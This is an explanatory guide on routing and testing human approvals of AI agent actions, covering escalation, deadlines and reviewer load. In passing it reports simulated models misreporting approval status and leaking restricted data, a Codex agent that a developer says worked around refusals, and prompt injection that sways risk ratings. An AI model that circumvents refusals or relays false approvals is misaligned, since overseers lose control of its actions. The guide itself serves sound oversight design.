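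The warning might not have changed the officials' minds. The engineers' evidence was weaker than it could have been, because the comparison under discussion covered only flights with damaged seals. The Commission found that the link with cold became much clearer when it included the undamaged flights. But the officials never got to consider even the weaker evidence. An approval request that passes through several people should therefore include every unresolved objection, in the objector's own words. If the shop's operations manager objects to the cleanup and the developer thinks the matter is settled, the next approver should see both opinions.

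### Questions that go to the wrong person

At other times the decision maker would know what to do, but the question goes to someone else. *Frequency and clinical importance of pages sent to the wrong physician* (Wong, Quan and colleagues, 2009) measured how often this happened with pages sent to doctors at two Toronto hospitals over two months in early 2008. The study covered more than 10,000 pages, according to HealthLeaders Media's *Paging study finds that the doctor is often out* (2009).

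About 14% of the pages covered in HealthDay's *Pages to Doctors Don't Always Hit the Mark* (2009) went to a doctor who was off duty and out of the hospital. Of these, 15% were emergencies and another 32% needed an answer within an hour. More than a third went to doctors who had been on call the day before. Wong, a doctor, blamed many of the errors on outdated paper schedules and swapped digits. On one of his Saturdays off, a nurse paged him about a patient with chest pains. The right doctor had been available all day, but someone had miscopied the pager number onto a whiteboard.

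The rate was similar at both hospitals even though they used different paging systems. The study didn't establish whether any patient was harmed. It counted only pages to off-duty doctors as errors, so the 14% excludes pages to doctors who were on duty but responsible for other patients.

The remedy was mostly administrative. *Less is More* (Kim, 2009) describes how Sunnybrook, one of the two hospitals, removed pager numbers from around the ward and kept them in one program linked to the doctors' schedules. One doctor on each medical team answered all the team's pages during a shift, so nurses paged the team instead of looking for a name. Wong told HealthDay that keeping the system up to date took about two hours a month. In 2009 the hospital was still studying whether the system worked. Ten years later, *Paging the Right Resident the First Time on General Internal Medicine* (Carson, Gottheil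 and colleagues, 2019) described staff at a Canadian teaching hospital still reporting that pages often went to the wrong residents.

A misdirected approval prompt is harder to notice than a page sent to the wrong doctor. An off-duty doctor who gets a call about an unfamiliar patient will tell the nurse, who will keep trying to reach the right doctor. A developer who receives a question that legal counsel should decide can simply click "allow". The action then runs, and the log contains an approval that looks like any other. The harness should therefore offer a "not mine to decide" button beside "allow" and "refuse". The organization could also count clicks on that button to find where its routing is out of date.

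### When the records of authority disagree

Before a harness can route a question, someone has to know who owns the decision, and an organisation's records may conflict on this. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (Shariff, 2026) gives the example of a company where discounts above 10% need approval from a regional commercial director, and a new director has just taken over. The written policy assigns the decision to the new director, but the previous one still has the permission in the sales software, and sales staff still ask the previous one because they trust that person's judgement. Sales and finance also calculate the percentage from different prices, so they may disagree about whether a discount exceeds 10%.

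Shariff made up this company to explain the problem, so the example isn't evidence of how common such conflicts are. In it, an agent that relied only on the software's permissions would refuse an approval from the person entitled to give it and might accept one from someone who has moved to another job. Shariff proposes comparing the approvers named in the system with the emails and notes behind past decisions, then asking staff whom they would really consult. Nobody has tested the method, but a small shop could try it on its last twenty unusual refunds in an afternoon.

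If the records disagree, the written policy should normally settle who decides, and the harness should hold the action until someone corrects the software. The previous director may still be the best person to ask for advice about an old customer, but their signature should not count as approval.

An agent that chooses the reviewer can also choose the wrong one. *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models in simulated company workflows, with the models playing the staff. In one workflow, a model had to choose a reviewer for a contract, and only one candidate had access to the policy needed to find the decisive problem. The model chose someone else in 149 of 240 runs (62%). The models tended to favour candidates who described themselves as confident over the one with access to the evidence. Of the changes tested, removing time pressure did the most to reduce wrong choices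 and to help reviewers find the problem.

The models were tested in a situation designed to expose the failure, so 62% isn't an estimate for real companies. Later steps also stopped most of the errors, and the whole sequence of failures continued through to approval in only six of the 240 runs. Still, the result is a good reason for the shop to look up the decision owner in a table that people maintain, rather than let the agent choose whoever seems suitable.

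Ma and colleagues also describe an approval chain in which procurement, legal and finance all sign a difficult contract, but nobody carries out the special review it needs. The example comes from their list of possible risks, which they didn't test. The same thing can easily happen among people who each assume that the others have checked. A simple defence is to ask each approver for the one judgement that belongs to them. "Do any of these 85 accounts still need to be kept?" is harder for counsel to sign without looking than "Approve cleanup?", and it makes clear whose job the check is.

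### A routing table for the shop

A routing table sets out in advance who decides about each kind of effect. The shop's might begin like this:

| Effect | Decision owner | Knowledge needed | Deputy | Who may not approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes accounts unused for a year | Head of customer accounts | How often customers come back after a long gap | Senior account manager | Anyone with a target for shrinking the database |
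| Deletes accounts with open orders | Operations manager | Which orders are still due | Shift lead | Anyone judged on the number of late orders |
| Deletes records under a legal hold | Legal counsel | What the hold covers | A named outside lawyer | Anyone involved in the dispute |
| Relies on a backup of the live database | Database administrator | Whether the backup restores | On-call engineer | The developer who wants the script to run |
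| Sends messages to customers | Head of customer service | What the shop has already told them | Customer service team leader | Anyone paid by the number of messages sent |
| Takes the quarter's refunds over budget | Finance manager | The total paid so far | The shop's owner | Anyone who promised or would receive a refund |

The table starts from effects because the same command can have any of them. The preview therefore determines whom the harness asks. If the preview finds no accounts under a hold, the harness doesn't ask counsel about the cleanup, which also reduces the number of prompts. If the preview can't establish an effect, such as whether the script contacts customers, the harness should ask the person who owns that effect.

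For the original preview, the harness would send the 1,300 accounts with open orders to operations and the 85 under a hold to counsel. The head of customer accounts would decide whether a year without a login is a sensible definition of "inactive". An account in both groups would need approval from both operations and counsel, because counsel's approval wouldn't cover its open orders. If counsel refused and everyone else agreed, the harness could prepare a new deletion without the 85 accounts.

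The last row of the table covers separate approvals that can add up to something nobody approved. In another of Ma and colleagues' simulated workflows, several service agents could each compensate a customer up to their own limit, with a shared cap on the total. The total exceeded the cap in 47 of 60 runs (78%). Someone has to be responsible for the total, and the harness has to keep a running count of it.

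As in the hospitals, the table should name roles and take the current holder of each from the staff schedule, and one person should be responsible for keeping the table correct. Using the schedule prevents a holiday or a promotion from sending questions to the wrong person. A deputy needs to have the owner's authority and enough of the owner's knowledge to decide, as well as be available. The shop should appoint deputies before anyone is late with an answer, or people will be tempted to treat an absent owner's silence as consent.

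Asking three people takes more time than asking one. Under the rule for asking, the extra time is justified for 41,200 permanent deletions but not for a typo on a product page.

### Who should not approve

The person who knows the most about a decision often has something to gain from it. The shop's shift lead may know which late orders are still due, but may also look better at the end of the month if those orders disappear. The shop can ask the shift lead to mark the finished orders and have the operations manager approve the list, so that the shift lead informs the decision but doesn't make it. If the operations manager has the same incentive, the decision should go to someone outside operations, who will know less and will need evidence such as delivery records.

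The Challenger decision shows how a financial interest can affect expert advice. The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their recommendation to accommodate a major customer, NASA. Their original recommendation had gone against the apparent wishes of the agency paying the company.

Power over the reviewer can have the same effect as money. Ma and colleagues asked language models to review a false report that blamed an outside supplier for an incident. The official conclusion blamed the supplier in 1.7% of runs when the claim came from an intern, and in 20% when it came from a vice-president with power over the reviewer. With the vice-president, the reviewers also opened fewer of the records that would have exposed the error. In a smaller test of 48 runs, power over the reviewer raised the error rate by 25 percentage points and the title alone didn't raise it,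 but the difference could be due to chance. Language models may also copy human deference without having a job to lose. Still, a junior lawyer could plausibly find it hard to refuse the shop's owner.

A harness can easily enforce some exclusions. When the table requires someone else's approval, requesters can't approve their own requests, even from a second account. In the red-team case that Kodathala and colleagues cite, such a rule would have stopped a destructive reset that the requester confirmed twice. A harness with access to the staff list can also send a decision outside the requester's reporting line.

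Favours between approvers are harder to detect. Ma and colleagues describe procurement and budget agents that rush each other's requests through while fully checking everyone else's, but this is also an untested illustration. An auditor could check whether two people approve each other's requests faster and more often than similar requests from others. A high approval rate alone wouldn't prove they were trading favours, because both might be lenient with everyone.

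### Approvals that arrive through another agent

Suppose legal counsel has an AI assistant, and the shop's cleanup agent asks it about deleting the 85 accounts. The assistant replies, "Legal has approved the deletion." The cleanup agent now has only a report of an approval. Counsel may have said "probably fine", approved a different list, or never seen the question. The assistant may also have asked a trainee or followed an instruction hidden in an email. The cleanup agent can't tell from the reply whether any of these happened.

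In a workflow about a customer discount, Ma and colleagues found that 38 of 150 final emails (25%) gave the wrong status, for example by presenting a discount as approved when it wasn't. In one run, a finance manager said in a meeting that they personally leaned towards supporting an 18% discount, which the pricing committee hadn't approved. A summary left out that limitation, the sales database recorded the request as reviewed, and the email told the customer that the discount was approved. The decision most often first changed in the database's status field, perhaps because the field was too short to include a condition such as "if the committee agrees".

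Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, gives the same guidance on relayed approvals. If another AI agent passes on an approval it has no authority to give, Claude should treat the message as a report of an approval, not as the approval itself. Authority to approve can't grow as it passes down a chain, and Claude should check consequential approvals against other information, especially when the action is harmful or irreversible. This guidance is sound, but a model may fail to follow instructions, as Summer Yue's agent did, so the harness still has to check approvals independently.

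The harness can distinguish a claim of approval from a record of it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, "Legal has approved" is soft information because the recipient can't verify it. An approval that counsel signed for this exact deletion is hard information. The harness can check it, so even an unreliable agent can deliver it. If the agent can only report that Legal approved, the harness should send the question directly to counsel.

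A signature is useful only if the person it names made the decision. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) argues that agents should have their own identities and shouldn't impersonate users. If the legal assistant works through counsel's login, its approvals will look like counsel's, and investigators may be unable to tell them apart later. The paper also requires delegated authority to narrow at each step. If counsel lets the assistant confirm which accounts are on the hold list, the assistant can pass on all or part of that power, but it can't give the cleanup agent permission to delete an account.

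A request must also include the limits on what the original requester may see and do. Ma and colleagues tested an assistant that asked a more privileged specialist agent for information on a user's behalf. Restricted information reached the user in 70 of 90 runs, and the specialist never asked what the user was allowed to see, although it had a way to do so. After they changed the workflow to send the user's permissions with the request, there were no leaks in 20 new runs with one model set-up. In the shop's case, a request to the legal assistant should state that it comes from a developer who is allowed to run the cleanup but not to decide about legal holds. Otherwise the assistant may answer as though counsel had asked.

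## Running an escalation: what to send, how long to wait, what silence means

The routing table lists legal counsel as the decision owner for the 85 accounts under a legal hold. The harness still has to send counsel the question, delay the deletion until they answer, and have a sensible fallback if they don't.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) defines escalation as an operation called Escalate. Its inputs are the agent's current state, the context of the decision and the authority who should make it. The system registers the request as pending and suspends the agent until that authority responds. Tallam tested the core of the policy engine but not the approval process with people, so the paper offers useful definitions but no evidence of how well escalations work.

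### What triggers an escalation

Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, distinguish a checkpoint, which pauses the work at a fixed step whatever the agent has produced, from an escalation, which the agent starts itself. An agent might escalate because its confidence is low, its inputs contradict each other, or the case is outside its remit. In one example, a public body's agent sorts incoming documents and emails them to the responsible unit. At first, an expert confirmed every dispatch. As the classifier improved, the designers dropped that checkpoint and sent the expert only low-confidence items.

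This works only if the agent is unsure in the right cases. The shop's agent may be sure that a year without a login means "inactive", so it would never ask. The shop therefore also needs fixed rules, such as sending counsel any deletion that includes data under a legal hold. An escalation should also start when a monitor returns "unknown" or the first approver clicks "not mine to decide".

The AWS guidance *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns against relying on a language model to decide when human review is needed if the model reads the same untrusted content as the request. Hostile text in that content could cause the model to rate the action as low-risk. AWS recommends that fixed rules make the decision, with a model's assessment as an optional input that the rules check.

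It helps to know why an agent escalated. In the *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), an agent that declines to continue gives a category, such as insufficient evidence, a policy conflict or the limit of its authority. Insufficient evidence calls for somebody who knows the facts, while a limit of authority calls for the decision owner. If agents keep escalating for the same reason, the cause may be a missing tool or an unclear policy, and fixing it would prevent those escalations.

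Early escalation seems to help. In a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) found that human help could make up for the agent's technical limits, though it took extra time. Help was much less effective once the customer's mood had worsened. Workers who stepped in before the algorithm alerted them resolved issues effectively and partly restored the customer's mood, but they chose which chats to enter and may have picked the more promising ones. The shop's harness should send the question to counsel as soon as the preview shows the 85 accounts, before the agent spends an hour trying other scripts.

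### What to send

AWS lists too little context among common mistakes, because a reviewer who sees only the proposed action can do little more than a token review. It recommends saving the agent's reasoning, the proposed action, the data sources and the possible consequences before notifying anyone. The reviewer should be able to open all this on the page where they answer. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) adds alternatives and a deadline to this information, and prevents changes to any of it once the system has created the task.

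The full package may run to many pages, while counsel needs to answer one question. The shop's message could look like this:

```
To            Legal counsel
Question      Must the shop still keep these 85 accounts?
Why you       They are on the legal department's hold list
If deleted    Permanent, except through an untested backup
So far        Nothing deleted; the cleanup is waiting
Evidence      [The 85 accounts]  [The hold list]  [The script's rule]
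Earlier       No previous answers or objections
Answer by     17:00 (goes to the outside lawyer at 13:00)
If no answer  The accounts stay

[Keep all 85]  [Release some]  [Release all 85]  [Not mine to decide]
```

The harness writes every line from its own records, and the agent's reasoning stays behind a link. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), a catalogue of design decisions based mainly on one harness Joshi built, similarly puts the harness's reason for asking before the agent's words. Joshi also describes a safer option for phones, in which a notification on a locked device lets the approver refuse a request but not approve it. Counsel could then keep the accounts with one tap but would have to open the page to release any.

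The message covers all 85 accounts at once because they raise the same legal question.

### While the request waits

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's website, describes a working prototype of this kind of routing at Nuro, a self-driving technology company. The engineer Kai Zhou built a hook that sent each pending action to a small model, which approved the routine 90%. The hook sent anything sensitive to Slack for a person to review. Zhou shelved the project when Anthropic released its own automated reviewer, but still manually checks work that affects other teams. The example shows that such routing is easy to build, but Vorwerck gives no figures for how quickly people answered or what they refused, so it doesn't show how much the routing catches.

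If the shop uses Slack, the agent should address the message to counsel by role, because everyone in a general channel can assume that somebody else will answer. The agent should also tell the developer that the cleanup is on hold, or the developer may start it again.

Tallam's Escalate suspends the agent completely. In the looser arrangement AWS describes, the system does other work while the approval is pending. The shop's agent could use the time to test the script on a copy of the database, provided the harness blocks anything that counsel might forbid. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording what an agent does during the delay, which would show whether it waited.

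Each request also needs its own identifier, so that counsel's answer can't approve a different request that arrived in the meantime. If the developer stops the agent, Joshi would withdraw all its open requests and reject any later answer to them.

### Deadlines and deputies

AWS treats setting no approval deadline as another common mistake, because the agent can stall indefinitely. Its workflow service, Step Functions, pauses the work and issues a token, which the approval application returns with the reviewer's decision. If the deadline passes first, the workflow can notify a second reviewer, escalate to management or fall back on a safe action, typically blocking the operation.

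Joshi points out that a timeout that refuses the action has a drawback, because it makes the decision for the person. Four of the five harnesses Joshi tested on this point wait without limit. Another option is to keep waiting but send one reminder. Much of the disagreement would be resolved if the harness recorded an expired request as "nobody answered" instead of "refused". The accounts stay either way, but the developer can see that counsel hasn't judged the question and can ask again.

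If nobody is there to answer, as in a scheduled overnight run, waiting achieves little. Joshi recommends refusing the request at once and telling the agent that nobody is present.

*SARC* (Besanson, 2026) bases the deadline on how long the action can be undone without growing costs. If the average wait for a reviewer is longer than that, the escalation is too slow to be useful. In the paper's example, a purchase order of €50,000 or more waits up to 600 seconds and then fails. The shop's deletion hasn't started, so counsel has longer, but the preview keeps getting older.

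The deputy needs a fair share of the time, because an outside lawyer who first hears about the 85 accounts at 16:55 can only guess or let the request expire. Counsel could acknowledge the message to show they have seen it, but this shouldn't stop the timer, since people sometimes forget messages they have acknowledged. In CHAP, a person ending a shift passes on the status, next step, obstacles and current policy limits, and the open tasks move only when the recipient accepts them.

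### Twelve cases an hour, or fourteen

Suppose a decision owner needs 4 minutes per case on average and can therefore handle 15 an hour. If cases arrive at random at an average rate of *λ* an hour, the simplest queueing model gives the average time from arrival to answer, in hours, as

*W* = 1 / (15 − *λ*)

| Cases per hour | Share of the owner's time | Average time to an answer | Cases that take over 30 minutes |
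|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40% | 7 minutes | 1% |
| 12 | 80% | 20 minutes | 22% |
| 14 | 93% | 60 minutes | 61% |
| 15 | 100% | Grows without limit | Nearly all, eventually |

These times include the 4 minutes of review. Two more cases an hour triple the wait because an owner who is nearly always busy has little spare time to clear a backlog. The model leaves out meetings and other work, so real waits would probably be longer.

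A percentage such as Nuro's 10% therefore means little until someone converts it into cases per hour. If four agents each propose 30 actions an hour and a tenth need a person, the owner gets 12 cases an hour. A fifth agent brings this to 15, and the queue never reaches a stable length. Besanson uses a version of this model with several reviewers and concludes that the escalation rule and the number of reviewers have to be set together.

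The same arithmetic shows why a busy owner starts to rubber-stamp. At 14 cases an hour, spending 12 more seconds on each would raise the average wait from one hour to three and a half. Cutting each review from 4 minutes to 2 would reduce the average wait to less than 4 minutes. Everyone waiting would notice the faster answers, but not the harmful requests that got through. *Queue & AI* (2026) makes the general point that review time competes with every other waiting task, so examining one task closely delays more of the others when the queue is long.

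There is some evidence from patent offices that people respond this way. Research cited in *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) found that after promotions that reduced their hours for each application, examiners searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less valid on average. Examining a patent takes far longer than approving a deletion, but the pressure is similar. So escalation can move the rubber-stamping from the developer to counsel, whose name makes the approval look more trustworthy.

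*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a maximum load per reviewer. Above that load, the system must slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. Adding reviewers helps a great deal if they share one queue. A second, equally capable owner would cut the average time at 14 cases an hour from 60 minutes to about 5.

### When nobody answers

Besanson requires the system to refuse a request if nobody can answer in time, because proceeding by default makes escalation meaningless when reviewers are overloaded. In the example with 14 cases an hour and a 30-minute deadline, proceeding by default would let up to 61% of requests go ahead without anyone judging them. An attacker or an impatient colleague could get a request through without review just by filling the queue.

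Refusing can also do harm. If a product page shows a price of $0, waiting for an absent manager may cost more than wrongly hiding the page for an hour. CHAP allows a default for small ambiguities. For example, when a customer has two active orders and mentions cancelling one, the agent can ask a colleague and follow a preset option if nobody answers. A sensible option would be to cancel only the order the customer mentioned, since the other can be cancelled later.

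There may be a reversible holding step between refusing and proceeding. Safin and Balta recommend staging for official records that have no undo. The shop could disable inactive accounts instead of deleting them and let customers restore them by logging in.

| Default | Suits | Shop example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Permanent loss, cheap delay | Deleting accounts under a legal hold | Work stalls, and people look for ways around the check |
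| Hold reversibly | Some cost from both acting and waiting | Disabling inactive accounts | Nobody returns to the decision |
| Proceed | Costly delay, small reversible mistake | Hiding a page with a $0 price | An absent owner approves everything |

A holding step must be harmless. Disabling an account doesn't qualify if it also cancels the customer's monthly order. The harness must also request approval again when the holding period ends. If it deletes the accounts automatically after 30 days, it is still treating silence as approval.

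### Returning the answer

In Tallam's design, the answer can be any of six operations. Counsel could *narrow* the agent's permissions so that it can't touch the 85 accounts, *modify* the deletion to leave them out, or *defer* it until the hold ends. Counsel could also *escalate* it to an outside lawyer or *pause* it, either for another check or indefinitely, which amounts to a plain refusal. The sixth, *rollback*, returns the agent to an earlier point and, as far as possible, compensates for anything that has already run.

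With these options, counsel doesn't have to reject a mostly good plan or accept a partly bad one. But counsel's changes can have unforeseen effects, so Besanson has the system recheck a modified action before it runs.

When an action is refused, the agent needs to know why. Joshi warns that a bare "denied" invites retries and workarounds. A better reply states whether the action was refused by a person, a rule or a safety check, or because nobody answered. It also confirms that the action didn't run and, for firm prohibitions, tells the agent not to pursue the same result another way. It is an open question whether models obey such text, so the harness has to enforce the refusal too.

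### Refusing an action or an approach

One developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several of Codex's requests while debugging. The agent eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the developer felt it had "worked around what I hadn't allowed it to do". The main problem was that the developer couldn't tell whether it had found a legitimate alternative.

Salerno and colleagues contrast the instruction "you are not allowed to read my passwords file" with a ban on any action that needs the password. An agent could obey the first and still use the password by finding it somewhere else. Counsel's refusal could be ambiguous in the same way, meaning either "don't run this script" or "don't delete these accounts by any means", so the approval page should let counsel choose. If counsel means the accounts, the harness should save the account numbers and block any later action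 whose preview includes them, whatever the command.

### Asking until someone agrees

Suppose each approver independently refuses a certain harmful request 80% of the time. With one approver, the request gets through 20% of the time. If the agent can try a second approver after a refusal, and then a third, the chance that someone approves rises to 49% (1 − 0.8³), because one mistake is enough even if each approver is reasonably careful.

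A refusal should therefore end the request for everyone. The deputy steps in only when the owner hasn't answered. If new facts emerge, such as a court order that ends the hold, the request should go back to counsel with the earlier refusal attached. Someone who thinks counsel is wrong can appeal to a named superior, who also sees counsel's reasons.

Request identifiers stop an agent from reusing an answer, but a reworded command would get a new identifier. The harness should also compare the commands' effects, so that a second script aimed at the same 85 accounts counts as the same request.

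### Several approvers

Extra reviewers add little if they share a mistaken belief, as Citibank's three did. Reviewers may also put in less effort when they know someone else is checking, which psychologists call social loafing.

In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) tested this with people who searched simulated mammograms for rare targets, either alone or as the first or second of two inspectors. Second inspectors showed no sign of loafing when they couldn't see the first inspectors' marks, but they spent significantly less time searching when they could. Pairs still found more targets than individuals in both experiments, so a second check can help even when it relies on the first. Cymek also cites an experiment closer to supervising agents, in which pairs who monitored an automated chemical plant together checked no more of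 its decisions than people working alone.

Hospitals have long relied on double-checking. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), Westbrook, Li, Raban and their colleagues observed 298 nurses giving medicines to children. According to Patient Safety Learning's summary of the study (2020), nurses mostly did the compulsory double checks, but rarely independently, and these checks made little difference to errors. Errors were rarer and less serious when nurses double-checked without being required to, perhaps because they chose the cases that worried them.

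*Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking in medication administration error detection?* (2026), a randomised simulation study, found that independent double checks helped experienced nurses catch errors but didn't help nurses early in their careers. The double checks also took about five minutes longer per set of medicines.

These results are another reason to ask each person only about their own part of a decision, as in the routing table. If an irreversible action needs two opinions on the same question, the harness should hide the first answer until the second person has responded, and run the action only if both approve.

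Sending everyone the same question also fills every queue. If 14 cases an hour go to all three of the shop's approvers, the average wait for each approver's answer is an hour, and work can't continue until the last one answers. If each case goes only to the approver responsible for the question it raises, and the cases divide evenly, the average wait for an answer is about 6 minutes.

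## Testing whether an approval step works

The shop now has a clear approval screen, a gate that runs only what the approver saw, and a table of decision owners. These could run smoothly for months without stopping anything harmful. To find out whether the approval step works, the shop has to send its approvers some harmful requests and count how many they refuse.

### Why ordinary records can't answer the question

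Approval rates don't show how many harmful requests approvers catch. Neither do logs, which record who clicked and when but not what that person would have refused. Logs can still give reason to suspect rubber-stamping. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests looking for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and for approvers who stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. A developer who spends two seconds on every screen is probably not reading it, but a two-minute review isn't proof of reading, because the developer may have been answering a message.

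Users' confidence and satisfaction can be misleading measures of whether an approval step works. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave people a clearer display of an agent's work, they became more confident but not meaningfully more accurate. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users may dislike systems that reduce their overreliance on AI. An approval step that makes people stop and think could therefore get low ratings in a staff survey.

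A test of an approval step has to count false refusals as well as missed threats, because a reviewer can catch every threat by blocking everything. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes a browser game in which players approved or refused a coding agent's commands against the clock. Across 409,000 decisions, 35.2% of players caught every threat, but only 20.8% did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands. Some of the others who caught every threat had blocked every command. About a third of the commands were threats, so the catch rates are a poor guide to ordinary work.

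### Two approvers with the same catch rate

Signal detection theory separates an approver's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones from their readiness to refuse. Suppose Ana and Ben each refuse 80% of harmful requests. Ana also refuses 5% of harmless ones, and Ben refuses 50%. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which is about testing how well people check AI-assisted work, gives the two standard formulas. In terms of approvals, they are:

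*d′* = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false refusal rate)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(catch rate) + *z*(false refusal rate)]

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 5% becomes −1.64. The first measure, *d′*, is how well someone tells harmful requests from harmless ones. It is 0 for someone who refuses both equally often. The second, *c*, is lower for people who refuse more readily.

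| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 80% | 80% |
| False refusal rate | 5% | 50% |
| Ability to tell requests apart (*d′*) | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| Readiness to refuse (*c*, lower is readier) | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Refusals in 1,000 requests, 5 of them harmful | 4 harmful, 50 harmless | 4 harmful, 498 harmless |

Telling Ben to be more careful would probably just make him refuse more. He needs a better screen, more knowledge of the work, or a different job. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) uses the same distinction to separate two possible effects of showing a reviewer a long account of an agent's steps. The account might seem so thorough that errors become harder to spot, which would lower *d′*, or it might give the reviewer more to doubt, which would lower *c*.

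The best readiness to refuse depends on how rare harm is and what each mistake costs. An approver should refuse when the evidence is more typical of a harmful request than of a harmless one by at least this factor:

(harmless requests ÷ harmful requests) × (cost of a false refusal ÷ cost of a missed harm)

With 5 harmful requests in 1,000, Ana's current readiness to refuse is about right if a missed harm is 73 times as bad as a false refusal. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the factor is 0.2, and she should refuse even when the evidence is up to five times more typical of a harmless request. She would then catch 97% of harmful requests but also refuse 28% of harmless ones, and the shop would soon ask her to stop. Urging approvers to be more cautious therefore has limits, and a screen that raises *d′* helps more.

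### Writing the requests

A planted request is a good test of reviewers only if it has a clear right answer. Turan found only moderate agreement about the risk of 125 agent actions (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). In the browser game, the command that most divided players displays a settings file, and 45.9% of them approved it. The command is harmless unless the file contains passwords, which many developers do keep there, so approving it is very weak evidence of a careless review.

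The shop could plant a request to delete 41,200 accounts when the user expected about 5,000, or to send a refund to a bank account the customer has never used. Each planted request should have a harmless twin, such as a refund of the same amount to the customer's usual account. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), which tests AI models rather than people, uses such "safe twins" to distinguish good judgement from a habit of refusing. The shop should also keep the wording of its planted requests secret, as the benchmark does with its planted records.

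The requests should cover every type of effect that matters. Players in the game missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands but 35.0% of those that went outside the task, such as reading stored passwords. They missed `npm run analyze` most often (64.7%). The name suggests a routine report, but the command ran a script that sent data to an outside server, and the game showed the script's contents just above the prompt. A test of only blatant deletions would make approvers seem more careful than they are, so the shop should report results separately by type of effect, time of day and the number of prompts the approver had already answered.

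Airport X-ray screening shows how hard it is to make a planted threat realistic. In threat image projection, software adds a stored picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag, then tells the screener that it was a test. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 of these images from one European airport. They found 34% of the images unrealistic, with a much higher rate when the software put the weapon among loose items in a tray (65%) than in a bag (8%). Some weapons appeared to pass through other objects, and others lay where a terrorist would be unlikely to hide them.

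Screeners at that airport detected 88% of the planted images, but Riz à Porta and colleagues think this probably overstates how many real threats they would find. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% for baggage screeners. The figures come from different tests and can't be compared directly, but they are a good reason not to treat an approver's score on planted requests as their real catch rate. The scores are more useful for comparing people, since screeners who find more planted images also do better on a separate certification test.

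The shop can make its planted requests more realistic by starting from a genuine one and changing a single fact, such as the payee.

### Keeping them harmless and rare

Anthropic kept its planted commands harmless by changing only the text on the screen. The shop's harness can keep a planted request harmless by giving it a fingerprint that matches no stored action. The harness holds the real request, records the approver's answer to the planted one, reveals the test and then shows the real request. It should reveal the test immediately, because an approver who thinks someone is stealing customer data may start shutting down servers. Someone on duty also needs to know which requests are tests.

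Planting more harmful requests gives results sooner, but it also makes them easier to spot because they are less rare. Real threats appear in well below 1% of airport bags, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026). If the shop plants one harmful request in every 100, at random, a developer who answers 50 prompts a day will see one about every two days.

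Planted targets can also make people better at finding real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, students searched displays for two rare letters. In one experiment, adding displays that mostly contained one of the letters raised detection of that letter in the ordinary displays from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other letter went from 66.9% to 69.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. In another experiment, the added displays never contained the second letter, and the students got no better at finding it. Planting only deletions might therefore not make a shop's approvers any better at noticing data leaks.

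The added displays doubled the share of displays that contained a target, from 20% to 40%, so one planted request in 100 may have a much smaller effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting planted cases didn't improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of seven earlier attempts to reduce misses, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. Planting requests is therefore well justified as a way to measure approvers' performance, but it may not improve it, and any improvement may fade when the tests stop.

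### How many are enough

At one planted request every two days, answering 30 takes the developer about 60 working days. If the developer catches 24 of them, the catch rate is 80%, but the 95% interval runs from about 63% to just over 90%, so the developer might miss more than a third of such requests or fewer than a tenth.

Dividing the results into groups makes each group's catch rate much less certain. If the 30 requests are split across three types of effect and between early and late in the day, each group has only five. Catching four of five is also 80%, but the interval runs from 38% to 96%. The shop would need roughly 250 planted requests to measure a catch rate of 80% to within about five percentage points. It would need about 80 before the change and 80 after it to have a good chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 60%.

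With so few requests, an approver may also catch all of them, and *z* of 100% is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number caught and 1 to the total, so six out of six counts as 6.5 out of 7, or 93%.

To test the approval screen, a large company can pool results from many approvers, which is better than testing one person repeatedly. A small company could instead test people in a single long session, but the results would probably be too favourable. In Evans and colleagues' study, for example, radiologists missed far fewer planted cancers in the laboratory than in their normal work.

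### Telling staff and giving feedback

Many employers already plant harmful requests in the form of phishing tests, which are simulated scam emails that record who clicks the link. Their main lesson is that the choice of test email can affect how many people click far more than training does. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, analysed eight months of tests on 19,789 employees at UC San Diego Health. Employees who clicked saw one of four training pages, except for a randomly chosen control group, who saw an error message.

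People in the training groups failed later tests only 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. But failure rates ranged from 1.8% for a message about an Outlook password to 30.8% for one about holiday policy. An employer that sent the holiday message in January and the password message in June would see its failure rate fall sharply even if nobody had learned anything. The shop should therefore draw its planted requests at random from the same set each time. If it changes the approval screen, it should keep some approvers on the old one for comparison.

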